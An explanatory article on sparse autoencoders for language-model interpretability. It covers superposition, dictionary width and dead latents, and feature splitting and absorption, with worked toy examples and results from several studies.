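# Feature splitting, absorption and the long tail of rare concepts in large models

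## Features, latents and sparse autoencoders

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the model's internal numbers into a sum of simpler pieces. People can label many of the pieces with a concept, such as Arabic text, the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. Researchers call the collection of pieces a dictionary.

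These dictionaries have known faults. In a larger dictionary, several narrower entries often replace a single broader one (feature splitting). An entry that looks general can fail to activate on cases it should cover because a narrower entry activates instead (feature absorption). Concepts that are rare in the training text may have no entry. These faults are a bigger problem for a safety auditor who wants a full inventory of what a model represents than for someone who only wants a few interesting examples.

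### Directions and superposition

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector per token, often thousands of numbers long, and these vectors are its activations. In some layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron, but most neurons are hard to interpret individually because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

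Most current work starts instead from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a property of the text as a *direction* in the space of activations. A direction can run across many neurons at once. If several properties are present, their directions add up:

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. The best-known evidence is older than large language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

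A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a model with a few thousand dimensions presumably needs to keep track of far more properties of text than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can store many more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only *nearly* perpendicular, which is called superposition. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $n$. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature produces a faint false signal in readouts along neighbouring directions. This interference stays small enough to filter out if only a few features are active at once.

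Elhage and colleagues showed this by training tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon.

An even smaller case, from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, is easy to check by hand. Two features are each either on (1) or off (0), and they share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first is on, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. The readout goes wrong only when both are on, because they cancel and $h = 0$ looks like neither. If each is on independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$. For $p = 1/100$ this is one input in ten thousand, and the readout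 recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. For $p = 1/2$ it recovers none of it. (The readout has to be nonlinear, in this case by treating negative values as zero. The best purely linear readout never gets past half the variance, however rare the features are.)

How much of this applies to real models is less certain, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features aren't proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features without any superposition. Some features may also not be single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that interpretable features sometimes have a more complicated geometry. Days of the week and months of the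 year, for example, seem to lie on circles, though researchers dispute what the circles mean. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption of superposition, which is a well-motivated working hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, it should be possible to recover that set from the activations alone. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and the SAE is an approximate method for it that takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues chose a simpler method partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover structure that the model itself cannot use.

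In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. They ran the model on a large body of text and recorded the middle layer's activation vector $x$ for each token. The entries of the SAE's dictionary are called latents, and the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number from $x$ for each latent $i$.

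$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Training sets the direction $e_i$ and the offset $b_i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. So latent $i$ fires when $x$ points far enough along $e_i$, and otherwise it contributes nothing. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction $d_i$ of its own and tries to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

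The constant vector $c$ is the same for every token, and $M$ is the number of latents. Training then adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds a positive amount for every latent that fires, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the decoder direction, prevents training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$ would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

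The autoencoder is trained on activations with this loss, without any concept labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model names a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Researchers therefore have to check whether each latent corresponds to anything people care about.

Researchers enforce sparsity in several ways. The L1 penalty, used above, grows with the total strength of the active latents, which drives most of them to zero but also shrinks the ones that stay active. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used it on OpenAI's GPT-4. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets any value below it to zero, leaves larger values unchanged, and penalizes the *number*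 of active latents. It comes from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

(Why not charge for the number from the start? Because a count moves in jumps, and ordinary training needs a slope to follow downhill. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from the encoder values that happen to land close to the threshold.)

### Width, L0 and dead latents

The width of a dictionary is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. L0 was below 300 in all three, so in the largest, fewer than one latent in 100,000 is active on a typical token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The rest is reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

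A latent is dead if it never fires on a large test sample, and alive otherwise. On a sample of 10 million tokens, roughly 2% of latents were dead in the 1-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. That leaves about 2.7 million alive latents in the 4-million dictionary and 12 million in the 34-million one, so making the dictionary eight times wider produced a little over four times as many alive latents.

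Many latents can be dead even when a dictionary has more features left to find. Gao and colleagues changed the initialization and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to model the reconstruction error, and only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead. Some latents that are counted as dead may also just be rare. A latent that tracks something occurring once in 50 million tokens has about a four in five chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, in which case it will be counted as dead.

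A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary that could store a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly using one latent per token, but a researcher would learn nothing from it.

### Concepts, features and latents

The Golden Gate Bridge is a convenient example for keeping apart some words that the literature tends to run together.

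The *concept* is "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". People can name it and judge whether a passage has it. The *feature* is whatever Claude 3 Sonnet represents about the bridge in its activations, whether or not anyone trains an SAE. The *latent* is entry 31,164,353 in the 34-million-latent dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, which fires on descriptions of the bridge and references to it. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although they trained the dictionary only on text.

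Ideally, features, latents and human concepts would match one to one. In practice, a latent is an estimate of a feature, and "Golden Gate Bridge" is a human description of what the latent seems to detect. A model may also have features that match no human concept. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. They considered several definitions of "feature" and found none fully satisfactory, but used the term to mean a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

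Many papers, including Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call latents "features". This makes "34 million features" sound like a discovery about Claude, when 34 million is a setting the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features, since many of the latents probably overlap.

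### Precision, recall and linear probes

Precision and recall measure how well a latent detects its concept. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. Suppose a sample of text contains 100 passages that mention the bridge, and a latent fires on 60 passages, 57 of which mention the bridge. Its precision is 57/60, or 95%, and its recall is 57/100, or 57%.

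Precision is much easier to check than recall. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade from 0 to 3 how well the text on which a latent fired matched the latent's description. This tests precision but cannot detect missed mentions, because it covers only text on which the latent fired. Measuring recall requires a separate set of text known to contain the concept. An auditor needs to know a latent's recall before treating its failure to fire as evidence that the concept is absent.

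Precision and recall swap when Gao and colleagues measure how well a written explanation predicts a latent, because they treat the latent's firing as the truth and the explanation as the detector. They describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" has excellent recall because it covers every firing, but poor precision because it also predicts firing on every other "stop". If the same latent is treated as a detector of the word "stop", it has excellent precision and poor recall. In another of their examples, an explanation built from short word patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was nearly always right when it predicted a firing but missed almost half of the firings.

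The standard alternative to a latent is a linear probe, a linear classifier for one concept. A researcher collects passages labelled by whether they mention the concept, takes the model's activation vector $x$ for each, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the mentions and negative for the rest. A single latent's encoder uses almost the same arithmetic, but its direction is learned by training the autoencoder to reconstruct all activations sparsely, rather than from labels.

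Probes tend to outperform SAEs at classification, as one would expect. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review a test by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations, even when examples were scarce or labels were noisy. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the latents coming from an imperfect reconstruction, which means they carry less information than the original activations.

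A linear probe can score low even when a feature is present. For example, a nonlinear readout can recover the two features that share one number almost perfectly, while no linear readout explains more than half the variance. A high score also doesn't prove that the model *uses* the property, because even a network with random weights makes many properties of its input linearly readable, as Shi and colleagues note. The larger limitation for an auditor is that training a probe requires a named concept and labelled examples.

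### Listing everything

Nobody can label examples of a danger they haven't thought of, so Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to "identify and enumerate over all features". With a complete list, a researcher could make claims of the form "nothing in this model does X" and could find problems that no one had looked for. Searching the activations directly can't replace such a list. Bricken and colleagues point out that the volume of the activation space grows exponentially with the size of the model, so they see no way to enumerate it unless it can be broken into parts that people can understand one at a time.

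Under Zipf's law, the $n$th most common item in a collection, such as the words of a language, is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one, so the item at rank one million appears about a millionth as often. If the concepts in training text follow anything like this pattern, most of them are in a long tail where each occurs very rarely. This rarity lets a model pack many features into one space, but it also gives an SAE very few examples of each to learn from, which makes a complete list of features hard to get.

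Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of latents is incomplete. An auditor therefore learns less from failing to find a latent for deception than from finding one, and how much less depends on what the dictionary leaves out. This raises the question of whether anyone can list all of a model's concepts and, if not, what an auditor can still conclude.

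## How feature splitting works

Bricken and colleagues gave feature splitting its name. Stated exactly, a latent in a small dictionary has split if a larger dictionary, trained on the same model's activations, contains two or more latents that point in nearly the same direction as the old one, fire on narrower sets of text, and together cover the text on which the old one fired. (In practice the cover often has holes, which is the separate fault of feature absorption.)

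### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent that seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and one of 16,384 had many more.

Two of the three were easy to tell apart because one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern at first, but the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode ASCII, the standard code for plain English characters. Its strongest examples contained stretches that decode to readable characters, while those of the other two latents did not.

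The best evidence that these distinctions exist in the model, and are not imposed by the dictionary, is how each latent affects the next-word prediction. The digit latent raises the odds of another digit much less than its siblings do. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, since two adjacent digits would have formed a single token, so a lone digit is never followed by another. The effects also differ when a latent for "the" in mathematical prose splits. The original latent favoured generic continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a machine-learning version favours "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory favours "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

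Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one width can both split and merge to form the latents at the next. A latent can therefore have more than one parent, although the word "splitting" suggests a tree in which each has only one.

### Why a wider dictionary gains from splitting

An invented example shows how splitting a feature can lower the training loss. Suppose the activation on every base64 token has a shared part $g$ of length 3. Tokens made of letters add a part $s_1$ and tokens made of digits add a part $s_2$, each of length 1. The three parts are perpendicular, and the two kinds of token are equally common.

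With one latent, the best direction is the average, $g + (s_1+s_2)/2$. On a letter token this leaves an error of $(s_1 - s_2)/2$, whose squared length is 0.5. With two latents, one can point along $g+s_1$ and the other along $g+s_2$, and the error is zero. Three latents could represent $g$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ separately, which a person would probably find clearest.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Squared error | Sparsity penalty |
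|---|---|---|---|
| "base64" | 1 | 0.5 | 3.08λ |
| "base64 letters", "base64 digits" | 1 | 0 | 3.16λ |
| "base64", "letters", "digits" | 2 | 0 | 4λ |

Adding a second latent removes the error and barely raises the penalty. Adding a third doesn't reduce the error further, and it raises the penalty by a quarter because two latents now have to fire on each token. So training settles on the middle row, which no longer has a separate latent for "base64", although both of its latents contain the base64 direction.

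The same pressure towards sparsity can also produce latents that combine concepts rather than refine them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two fire on a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have one for each pairing of colour and shape, so only one fires. The wider dictionary is sparser, but it contains no new information and no longer has a latent for "blue".

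### San Francisco and the earthquakes

Templeton and colleagues compared "San Francisco" latents across their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They found one in the dictionary with 1 million latents, two in the 4-million dictionary, and eleven in the 34-million dictionary. The new latents lay close to the original and represented more specific concepts.

Latents for San Francisco made up roughly one in a million of the alive latents in each dictionary. This is only one case, and the similar proportions may be a coincidence. But if every concept split at this rate, a dictionary could grow twelvefold without covering any new concepts.

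Some latents in larger dictionaries represent new concepts rather than pieces of an older latent. Near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries have a group of latents about earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues found nothing corresponding to them in that neighbourhood of the 1-million dictionary, and even its nearest latents did not seem related.

A new latent may, though, represent information that the smaller dictionary already captured through a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Similarly, the smaller dictionary might have reconstructed earthquake activations tolerably well from other latents. Finding out requires measuring the reconstruction, because labels and neighbours don't show how accurate it was.

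### Stitching one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues took a latent from a larger SAE, added its contribution to a smaller SAE's reconstruction, and checked whether the error rose or fell. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the latent repeats something the smaller SAE already supplies, and they call it a *reconstruction latent*. A reconstruction latent can be added only if its counterparts in the smaller SAE are removed.

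Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below a chosen cut-off with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. They set the cut-off where added latents stop helping, which was about 0.7 on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small but 0.4 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The number of "novel" latents therefore depends partly on a judgement about where to set it.

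One novel latent in a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29. The larger dictionary's error rises only about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller dictionary was missing something about the phrase.

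Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel in this sense, and the other 879 restated what 768 had expressed before. The cut-off can't have produced most of the novel latents by accident, because only 6% of latents counted as novel when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the *same* width. At this tiny scale, then, most of the added capacity went to new information, unlike in the San Francisco case. Adding the novel latents alone cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, about half of the total improvement between the two widths. The rest came from replacing old latents with finer versions, which also lowered the number of latents active per token.

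Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues therefore asked whether the latents of a wide dictionary could be decomposed.

### Einstein in parts

A meta-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. In one experiment, a meta-SAE with 2,304 "meta-latents" was trained to reconstruct each decoder direction of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using about four meta-latents per direction.

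The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents with the nearest directions from the ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So many of the separate latents in a wide dictionary are combinations of latents already found in a narrow one.

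The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% may well include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues also tested whether the parts make sense to a reader. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing, but the four wrong answers were random latents, which makes the test fairly easy. These results show that the latents can be broken down further, but not that the model itself assembles them from those parts.

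### Detecting a split with labels

Stitching needs two dictionaries, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) measures splitting inside a single dictionary, using labeled concepts. The concepts are first letters, such as whether a token starts with L.

The measure relies on the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

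They train a *k-sparse probe*, a linear probe that uses only $k$ latents. To choose the latents, they train a probe on all of them with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, then keep the $k$ with the largest weights. They fit the probe with one latent, then two, and so on. If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count a split.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, two latents correspond to the concept "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on those that begin with an uppercase "L". A probe that uses only one of them misses most of the other's cases, so adding the second raises F1 sharply. For the letter N, adding a second latent barely changes F1.

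The threshold of 0.03 came from inspection, because visible splits produced jumps in F1 of 0.05 to 0.1. When the first latent has perfect precision and the second catches everything the first misses, F1 rises by more than 0.03 only if the first latent missed at least 6% of the cases. The measure is therefore good at detecting splits into a few large pieces, but a wide dictionary could split dozens of small pieces off a concept, each covering 1% of its cases, and the measure would not count any of them.

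Chanin and colleagues found more splits in dictionaries with a lower L0, meaning fewer active latents per input. We would expect this from the worked case above, because a general latent and a specific one that fire together count as two active latents.

### A choice of resolution, or a counting problem

Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of splitting necessarily a problem, because both L latents are easy to find and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the task. Bricken and colleagues were more positive. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, with similar features packed tightly together, which an unlimited dictionary would return. A small dictionary would then summarize that set, and finding the "correct" number of latents would matter less. Their work on base64 fit this pattern, with a coarse dictionary revealing the category and a finer one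 revealing what was inside it.

Leask and colleagues conclude instead that no single dictionary width gives a unique and complete list of indivisible units. If wider dictionaries were approaching such a list, their latents should become more elementary as width grows, but the meta-SAE results suggest that many become more composite. They advise researchers to try several widths and keep what suits the task. In their tests on eight labelled datasets, the accuracy of a probe reading one latent had no simple relation to width.

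The first reading seems right for someone who wants to understand a particular latent, and splitting does little harm there. The second matters a great deal when measuring how much of a model a dictionary covers, because the number of latents is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of concepts the dictionary expresses. Nine latents can stand for six concepts, as with the coloured shapes, and a dictionary can use many latents to tile one continuous quantity. Two latents can also jointly specify a third concept that has no latent of its own, as with New York City.

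### Training the same dictionary twice

If latents mark real divisions in the model, a second dictionary trained the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

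Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared between the two seeds. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent under the other seed fired on fragments inside longer words.

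This seems to conflict with the 94% agreement that Leask and colleagues found between dictionaries of equal width. The training method explains much of the gap. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries with an L1 penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, and also found more overlap with L1 when they compared methods on GPT-2. Overlap also fell as Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries grew wider. This could mean that wide dictionaries split concepts along arbitrary lines, but wide dictionaries also contain more rare latents that have had little training, and longer training did raise the overlap. Paulo and Belrose did not separate split latents from the others, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

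Later work suggests that dictionaries disagree partly because they divide the same small subspace into different latents, much as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same tabletop. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one reappears in a fresh training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but together they spanned regions of activation space that did recur from run to run.

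*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single training run is often enough to predict which latents will be unstable. A statistic measuring how closely other latents crowd around a given latent ranks a stable latent above an unstable one more than 80% of the time. Splitting can produce this crowding because the pieces of a split latent point in similar directions. An auditor should probably trust the eleven San Francisco latents as a group more than the exact boundaries between them.

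### Whether the general latent comes back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend something close to the original conjecture. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of "atomic" features and prove that, under certain conditions, wider dictionaries recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. In this theory, splitting is an intermediate stage as dictionaries widen. A small dictionary has one latent for "pet". A medium one has "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", but no single latent that fires on all pets. A large one has room for separate "pet", "dog" and "cat" latents.

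In the invented base64 case, that last step brought no benefit, but only because the shared part and the specific part always had the same strengths. If their strengths vary independently, no fixed mixture of the two fits every token, so separate latents reduce the error, provided training allows both to fire.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger ones. Latents for words beginning with "a" changed as the theory predicted. At 512 latents, one latent had a recall of at least 0.88 on each of four groups of words, those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048, the best general latent had a recall of only 0.24 on "ab" words and below 0.4 on "ap" and "as" words, and narrower latents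 had taken over. At 131,072, a general latent again had high recall, at least 0.93 on all four groups, and there were also separate latents for each group.

The mid-sized gap disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per text as the largest. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from limiting the number of active latents too tightly, and they suspect that the sparsity penalty for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries was too strong. On this account, the Alcatraz and Presidio latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent are mixtures that share a San Francisco component, and a better-trained dictionary would contain that component only once.

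This is the most serious challenge to the view that splitting has no end. However, the evidence comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as a natural next test. They also treat the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so "pure" means pure relative to that dictionary. Relaxing the limit on active latents might restore the general latent but make the rest of the dictionary harder to reproduce. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds when more latents could be active, and in *Neighbor Crowding* the share of stable latents fell from about 64% with 64 active latents per token to almost none with 256.

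No one has yet shown how to choose the limit for a frontier model so that the number of latents matches the number of concepts. The 12 million alive latents in the largest Claude dictionary include an unknown number of splits and mixtures, and Leask and colleagues did not apply stitching to dictionaries close to that size. A claim that a model has eleven San Francisco features is meaningful only alongside the dictionary width, sparsity setting and training run that produced the count.

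## How feature absorption works

In feature absorption, a latent that seems to detect a concept fails to fire on some true examples of it, and a more specific latent supplies the concept's direction there instead. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which makes latents hard to count but usually produces pieces that are easy to find and label.

Chanin and colleagues coined the term "feature absorption" and describe it in features that form a hierarchy, where a child feature is present only when its parent is. Every token that spells "short" also starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". In a dictionary with absorption, the "starts with S" latent fires on most S words but not on "short". The "short" latent fires there, and its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction as well as what is specific to the word. The reconstruction can still be good,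 but anyone reading only the "starts with S" latent would conclude that the token doesn't start with S.

The split between uppercase and lowercase "L" latents is harmless by comparison, because both are plainly about the letter L. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post by the same group on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with a "starts with L" latent that has several exceptions and a "lion" latent that encodes both lions and the letter. Someone looking for spelling latents would be unlikely to check one for lions. The exceptions are also missing from the usual list of a latent's strongest examples, since that list contains only text on which the latent fired.

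In the hypothetical base64 case, two narrower latents divided all the base64 tokens between them and left no general latent. The feature "starts with S" is different because it also covers many words that have no latent of their own. The general latent stays in the dictionary to represent those words, so it looks intact.

### Four artificial features

To find out what causes absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The four features were perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%, always with a strength of 1. Each SAE had four latents and an L1 penalty.

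When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each feature. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 appear only when feature 0 was present, though still in 5% of inputs. This made feature 0 the parent and feature 1 its child. The parent appeared with the child in 5% of inputs and without it in 20%.

The parent's latent now fired only when the parent was present without the child. The child's latent fired on the same inputs as before, but its decoder direction had become a mixture of parent and child. For an input containing both, the LessWrong post gives values of 0 for the parent's latent and 1.42 for the child's. The latents for the two independent features did not change.

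The value 1.42 is close to the expected $\sqrt{2}$. The sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a latent with a unit direction along that sum must fire at $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct it. Two separate latents would each fire at 1, giving an L1 penalty of $1+1=2$. Leaving out the two independent features, the expected L1 penalty is as follows.

| Input | Share of inputs | Penalty without absorption | Penalty with full absorption |
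|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.271 |

Without absorption, the average penalty is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$, because the parent's latent fires on a quarter of inputs and the child's on a twentieth. With full absorption, it is $0.20 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.271$, about 10% lower. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so absorption also lowers the loss.

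The parent's latent now fires on 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, so its recall is 80%. Its precision is still 100%.

### Why the loss favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that this wasn't an accident of one training run. Let $v_1$ be the parent's direction and $v_2$ the child's, and let $\delta$ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). They consider a family of SAEs with these encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$:

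$$e_1 = v_1 - \delta v_2, \quad d_1 = v_1, \qquad e_2 = v_2, \quad d_2 = v_2 + \delta v_1$$

If only the parent is present, latent 1 fires at 1, latent 2 doesn't fire, and the reconstruction is $v_1$, as it should be. If both are present, the subtracted term in $e_1$ lowers latent 1 to $1-\delta$, while latent 2 fires at 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)v_1 + (v_2 + \delta v_1) = v_1 + v_2$$

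which is exact for every value of $\delta$. The child's latent adds back precisely as much of the parent's direction as the parent's own latent has lost. Meanwhile the two latents sum to $2-\delta$ on these inputs. If parent and child occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. However rare the child is, some absorption is cheaper than none, and full absorption is cheapest.

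For the toy model, this formula gives a penalty of 0.25 at full absorption, not 0.271. The penalty in the proof counts only how strongly the latents fire, so $d_2$ can grow to length $\sqrt{2}$ without increasing it. If the penalty includes that length, as in the loss that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude, an input with both features has a penalty of $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This also falls steadily, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$, so the conclusion still holds, but the reduction is smaller.

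The proof compares solutions within one family, under the simplifying assumptions of perpendicular features, fixed strengths and a perfect hierarchy. It shows that a solution with absorption has a lower loss than the one without, but not that training will find the lower-loss solution. The toy experiment shows that training does find it, though only on a very small scale.

The L1 penalty can also favour extra latents when there is no hierarchy. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, study single features that occupy several dimensions, such as the months of the year arranged in a ring. They prove that adding another decoder direction can lower the L1-regularised loss when the existing directions could already reconstruct the feature exactly. Similarly, in the toy model, a latent that points directly at a common combination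 incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two latents that add up to it.

Changing the penalty doesn't remove the problem. Chanin and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with a batch TopK SAE, which caps the average number of active latents per input, here at two. Of the twelve features, the parent was present in 40% of inputs and the child in 60% of those, while each of the other ten appeared independently 15% of the time. That comes to about 2.1 features per input, slightly over the cap. If one latent represents the parent and child when they occur together, the average number of active latents falls to 1.9, which is under the cap. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern.

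### Partial absorption

Features in a real model presumably vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly around 1. A single merged direction can't follow this variation, because it contains parent and child in a fixed ratio. The parent's latent compensated by firing weakly. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, at 0.12 when the parent had strength 0.90, and not at all when the parent had strength 0.75. An auditor who counted any value above zero as a detection would catch two of these three inputs, but would miss all three with a threshold of 0.5.

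Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the parent was absent from 5% of the child's appearances, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. The LessWrong post reports that raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 in this setting stopped the parent's latent from firing on the shared inputs, making the absorption complete again.

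This matters because loose associations are very common, and may be more common than strict hierarchies. The post lists "dogs are animals", "the sky is blue" and "3 is a number" as pairs that would be at risk of absorption, and says it is hard to think of a concept that has no such relation to another.

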